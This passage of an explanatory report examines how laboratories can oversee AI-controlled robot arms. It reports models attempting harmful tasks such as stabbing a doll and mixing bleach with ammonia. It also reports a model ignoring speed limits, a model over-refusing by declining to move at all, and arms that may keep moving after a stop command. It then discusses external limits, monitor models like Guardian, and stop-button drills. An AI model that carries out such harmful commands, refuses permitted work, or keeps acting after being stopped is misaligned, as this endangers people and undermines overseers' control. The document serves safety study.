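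The third was tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. A robotics student couldn't get useful help from ChatGPT in the field because she couldn't describe how her robot was moving. Another participant's workplace considered using AI to place fragile clusters of cells under a microscope, but decided a person would be more reliable. People adapt easily when something unexpected happens, such as a pipette falling on the floor and contaminating a glove.

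Some of these barriers will last longer than others. The complaint about the student having to describe the robot's movement is partly about chatbots, because a model with a camera doesn't need the description. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but the rat will be no less valuable.

The participants also described their ideal assistants, including systems that record a laboratory's practical knowledge, monitor experiments in several rooms, check whether a scientist is too tired for delicate work, scout field sites, and help with physical chores. Most wanted an assistant that stays in the background, though several wanted it to interrupt when a serious mistake was imminent. One preferred a robot that would "raise its hand or flash until I touch it".

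In many of these designs, the AI watches the scientist's work, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Watching is also an easier job for a model with weak spatial reasoning, because a false alarm about an open door does less damage than a badly aimed gripper.

Hou and colleagues studied only twelve people, who can't represent science as a whole. They note that their participants were probably more open to AI than average and that many were early in their careers. The researchers also heard descriptions of the work instead of watching it. But Douglas (2025) found a similar preference in interviews with researchers in five fields, including materials science and synthetic biology, who stressed the importance of keeping a person involved.

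### Limits outside the model

A laboratory could try to replace some expert oversight with limits that the model can't override. Robocurve's RoboHarm tests show why the model's own refusals aren't enough. Researchers asked three models to carry out five dangerous tasks with real robot arms, 20 times each. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.

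*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit safety refusals in the 300 trials. Twenty came from Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to stab the doll every time. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted the other four tasks in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

The doll task was the only one whose instruction named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so either feature could explain the refusals. In the other tasks, the model had to work out the danger from the objects. This fits the LABSHIELD results, where GPT-4o refused most of the gravest tasks but often failed to stop for hazards such as broken glass. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extended the comparison to seven models, testing all of them in text and simulation, and six on a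 real robot. The models' refusals in text did not carry over to robot control.

Popular AI rightly concludes that the machine needs its own limits, but the usual limits wouldn't have prevented most of these tasks. Putting a can on a burner requires no unusual force, speed or position. To block it, the driver would need data on what the can contains and whether the burner is on. A person can more simply keep bleach and ammonia out of the arm's reach, or wire the burner so it can't light while the arm is nearby.

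Limits work better when a sensor can measure the danger directly. In one test in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the distance reading was 0.85 m and the rules allowed 30% of full speed, but the command was to move at 60%. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked all three sensors correctly and then refused to move at all. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent at slowing to the permitted speed. A driver could apply the rule without involving the model:

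speed = the smaller of the requested speed and the permitted speed

The robot would then move at 30%, regardless of the model's command. This still depends on the sensor, and a depth camera that fails to detect a clear glass beaker will overestimate the free space.

Fixed scripts are easier to test than a model that decides as it goes, but they fail when somebody moves a rack. To catch this, a script could, for example, start by photographing a printed marker on the rack and stop if the marker has shifted by more than a millimetre. The expert would then need to come only when this check failed. The check covers only the rack, so it would miss a bottle left in the arm's path.

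### A second model as monitor

A second model can look for problems that nobody wrote into a script. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a small open model, on more than 36,000 examples of robot successes and failures. It checks the plan before the robot starts, then compares pictures from before and after each step to judge whether the step succeeded.

It correctly confirmed 91% of successful steps and caught 76% of failed ones. Its performance depended on the kind of failure.

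| What went wrong | Share Guardian caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 96% |
| The gripper missed the object | 89% |
| The gripper didn't close | 86% |
| The robot handled the wrong object | 85% |
| The object ended in the wrong place or state | 61% |

The last kind is the hardest to see because the robot has handled the right object and finished the movement, and only the final position or condition is wrong. In one example, Guardian detected that a pot had moved to the correct side of a stove but not that it was above the burner instead of below it. When checking plans, it also failed to detect that an object was upside down. Pacaud and colleagues traced 68% to 93% of its errors, depending on the test, to wrong descriptions of the pictures and the rest to faulty reasoning. The monitor therefore shares some spatial weaknesses with the models it would be monitoring.

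Guardian's usefulness also depends on how often the robot fails. If a robot succeeded at 950 of 1,000 steps, Guardian would catch 38 of the 50 failures. It would also raise about 86 false alarms, so only 31% of its 124 alarms would be real. The failure rate would drop from 5% across all steps to about 1.4% among the steps Guardian approved, or to 2.2% if all the failures were misplaced objects.

That is a real improvement, but 12 undetected failures in 1,000 steps may be too many for irreplaceable samples. The calculation also assumes that the monitor makes mistakes at its usual rate. If both models use the same camera and it picks up a misleading reflection, the monitor is more likely to approve the steps that the first model got wrong. A different camera angle or a weight sensor may add more protection than another model using the same image.

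Pacaud and colleagues also used monitors with a real robot arm on three tasks, such as stacking cups. When a monitor reported a failure, the system could replan or retry up to three times. In half the trials, people disturbed the scene by moving an object or swapping it for another. The totals below combine the three tasks.

| Monitor | Normal trials | Disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
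| The same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Guardian's gain in the disturbed trials is far too large to be due to chance. The untrained monitor also helped in those trials. It seems to have interrupted good work in the normal trials, although the drop of six successes could be due to chance. A laboratory that adds a monitor should therefore measure its false alarms as well as the failures it catches.

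*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors scientists as they work. The scientist wears smart glasses that send video to a model in clips of about 5 to 10 seconds. The model compares the work with the written procedure and warns the scientist about problems such as a break in sterile technique or the wrong incubation time.

On more than 200 videos of real laboratory work, leading general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored only about 2 out of 5 at identifying errors. After training on laboratory videos, the largest LabOS model exceeded 90% accuracy at detecting errors in examples kept out of its training. The two figures use different scales. The test examples came from the same collections as the training data, so accuracy could be lower in an unfamiliar laboratory. Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false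 alarms.

The glasses record only what the wearer faces, so they would miss an incubator left open in another room. A robot arm moving at 25 cm a second travels 25 cm in the one second a person takes to react, and 1.25 m during a five-second clip. A monitor of this kind can catch a missed step in a procedure, but it is too slow to prevent a collision, which requires a force or distance sensor that stops the motor directly.

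### The case against constant watching

Expert time is often the scarcest resource in a laboratory. A scientist who watched WetRobo's agent get its first grip on a bottle cap would have spent about an hour on a job that takes seconds by hand. Watching can still make sense while the agent writes a program it will reuse many times, but constantly watching routine runs removes most of the benefit of automation.

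People also make mistakes. One of Hou and colleagues' participants described a labmate who left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work for weeks. Another said that people commonly forget to switch on a recording system and collect no data. These people were juggling several tasks, so their lapses don't show how well someone would do if their only job was to watch. But someone watching a robot that fails once in a thousand steps sees almost nothing go wrong for hours and may not be paying attention when the robot fails.

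Rapid progress is another reason not to make rules permanent. Anthropic says models are getting better at robotics, and success at putting a block in a bowl rose from 5% to 95% between models released three months apart. A rule requiring a person to watch every such movement would have become outdated within months. Excessive caution is also a problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 31 behavioural problems per session in the humanoid benchmark, and the largest group, nearly 14, were refusals to do things it should have done.

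But progress is uneven. The model that nearly always put the block in the bowl mostly failed with the puzzle piece. Greater skill can also make a model more dangerous. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* points out that clumsiness often prevented harm in RoboHarm. When asked to put a screwdriver in a toaster, Fable 5.1 succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7. A more dexterous model with the same judgement would succeed more often, so better handling alone does not justify reducing oversight.

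### Evidence for reducing oversight of a particular task

Whether watching is worthwhile depends on the probability p that an attempt fails, the share q of failures that a watcher would prevent, and the loss L from each failure. Watching saves more than it costs when

p × q × L > cost of watching

Suppose a robot fails 1% of the time and a person watching it would prevent 80% of the failures. If a dropped tube takes five minutes to replace, watching saves an average of 2.4 seconds per tube, so it isn't worth spending even a minute on. If a failure destroys 500 hours of work, watching saves an average of four hours per attempt. This calculation covers lost time and materials, and a laboratory shouldn't use it to justify risking a scientist's safety for convenience.

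The same reasoning gives a target for testing. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot performs the eight-hour rat surgery and a failure wastes 500 hours of preparation. With q at 80%, eight hours of watching saves more time on average than it takes unless the failure rate is below 8/(0.8 × 500), or 2%. By the method used for the robot trials, it would take 183 successful operations in a row to bring the upper end of the 95% interval below 2%. A laboratory could need many years to collect that evidence for the surgery, because each rat takes several months to prepare, but it could run 183 trials with capped tubes of water in a few days.

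According to *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, a clean test record can put an upper bound on a robot's violation rate but cannot certify that the robot will never commit a violation. In one set of 500 turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash committed one serious violation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.1%. At that rate, a robot that takes 500 turns a day would average five or six serious violations daily.

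A laboratory should also run the trials with its own cameras, glassware and lighting, and with the exact combination of model, harness and control interface it plans to use. It should repeat at least some of the trials after changing any part of this setup, since Astra's success with the bottles depended heavily on its controls.

Ordinary runs contain few surprises, so researchers should also create faults on purpose, as Carnegie Mellon did with its rotated plate. They could hide a jam from the model, swap a full bottle for an empty one or cause harmless foam in a well. The model has to stop, change its approach or ask for help before repeated attempts make things worse, but it doesn't have to solve every problem. Mixing in normal runs would show how often it stops without a reason.

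A laboratory needs a different test before it stops having an expert check the results. It could have the system analyse samples whose composition the system doesn't know, including some with no valid result, then compare the system's conclusions with an independent measurement. The most worrying outcome would be the system reporting a failed experiment as a success. QuEra's laser program did not report any of its five failed trials as a success.

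The stop button needs to be tested separately. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for AI agents that operate telecom networks. An employee withdraws the agent's permission halfway through a series of harmless changes, then checks independently whether the remaining changes still go through. Robots can also keep acting after a stop command. Robocurve's improved controls let Astra send several commands at once, so the arm might still carry out queued moves after the model is interrupted. A laboratory could queue ten small movements with an empty gripper, press stop after the third and see whether the arm moves again. It should then repeat the test with a flask of water, because a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop whatever it is holding.
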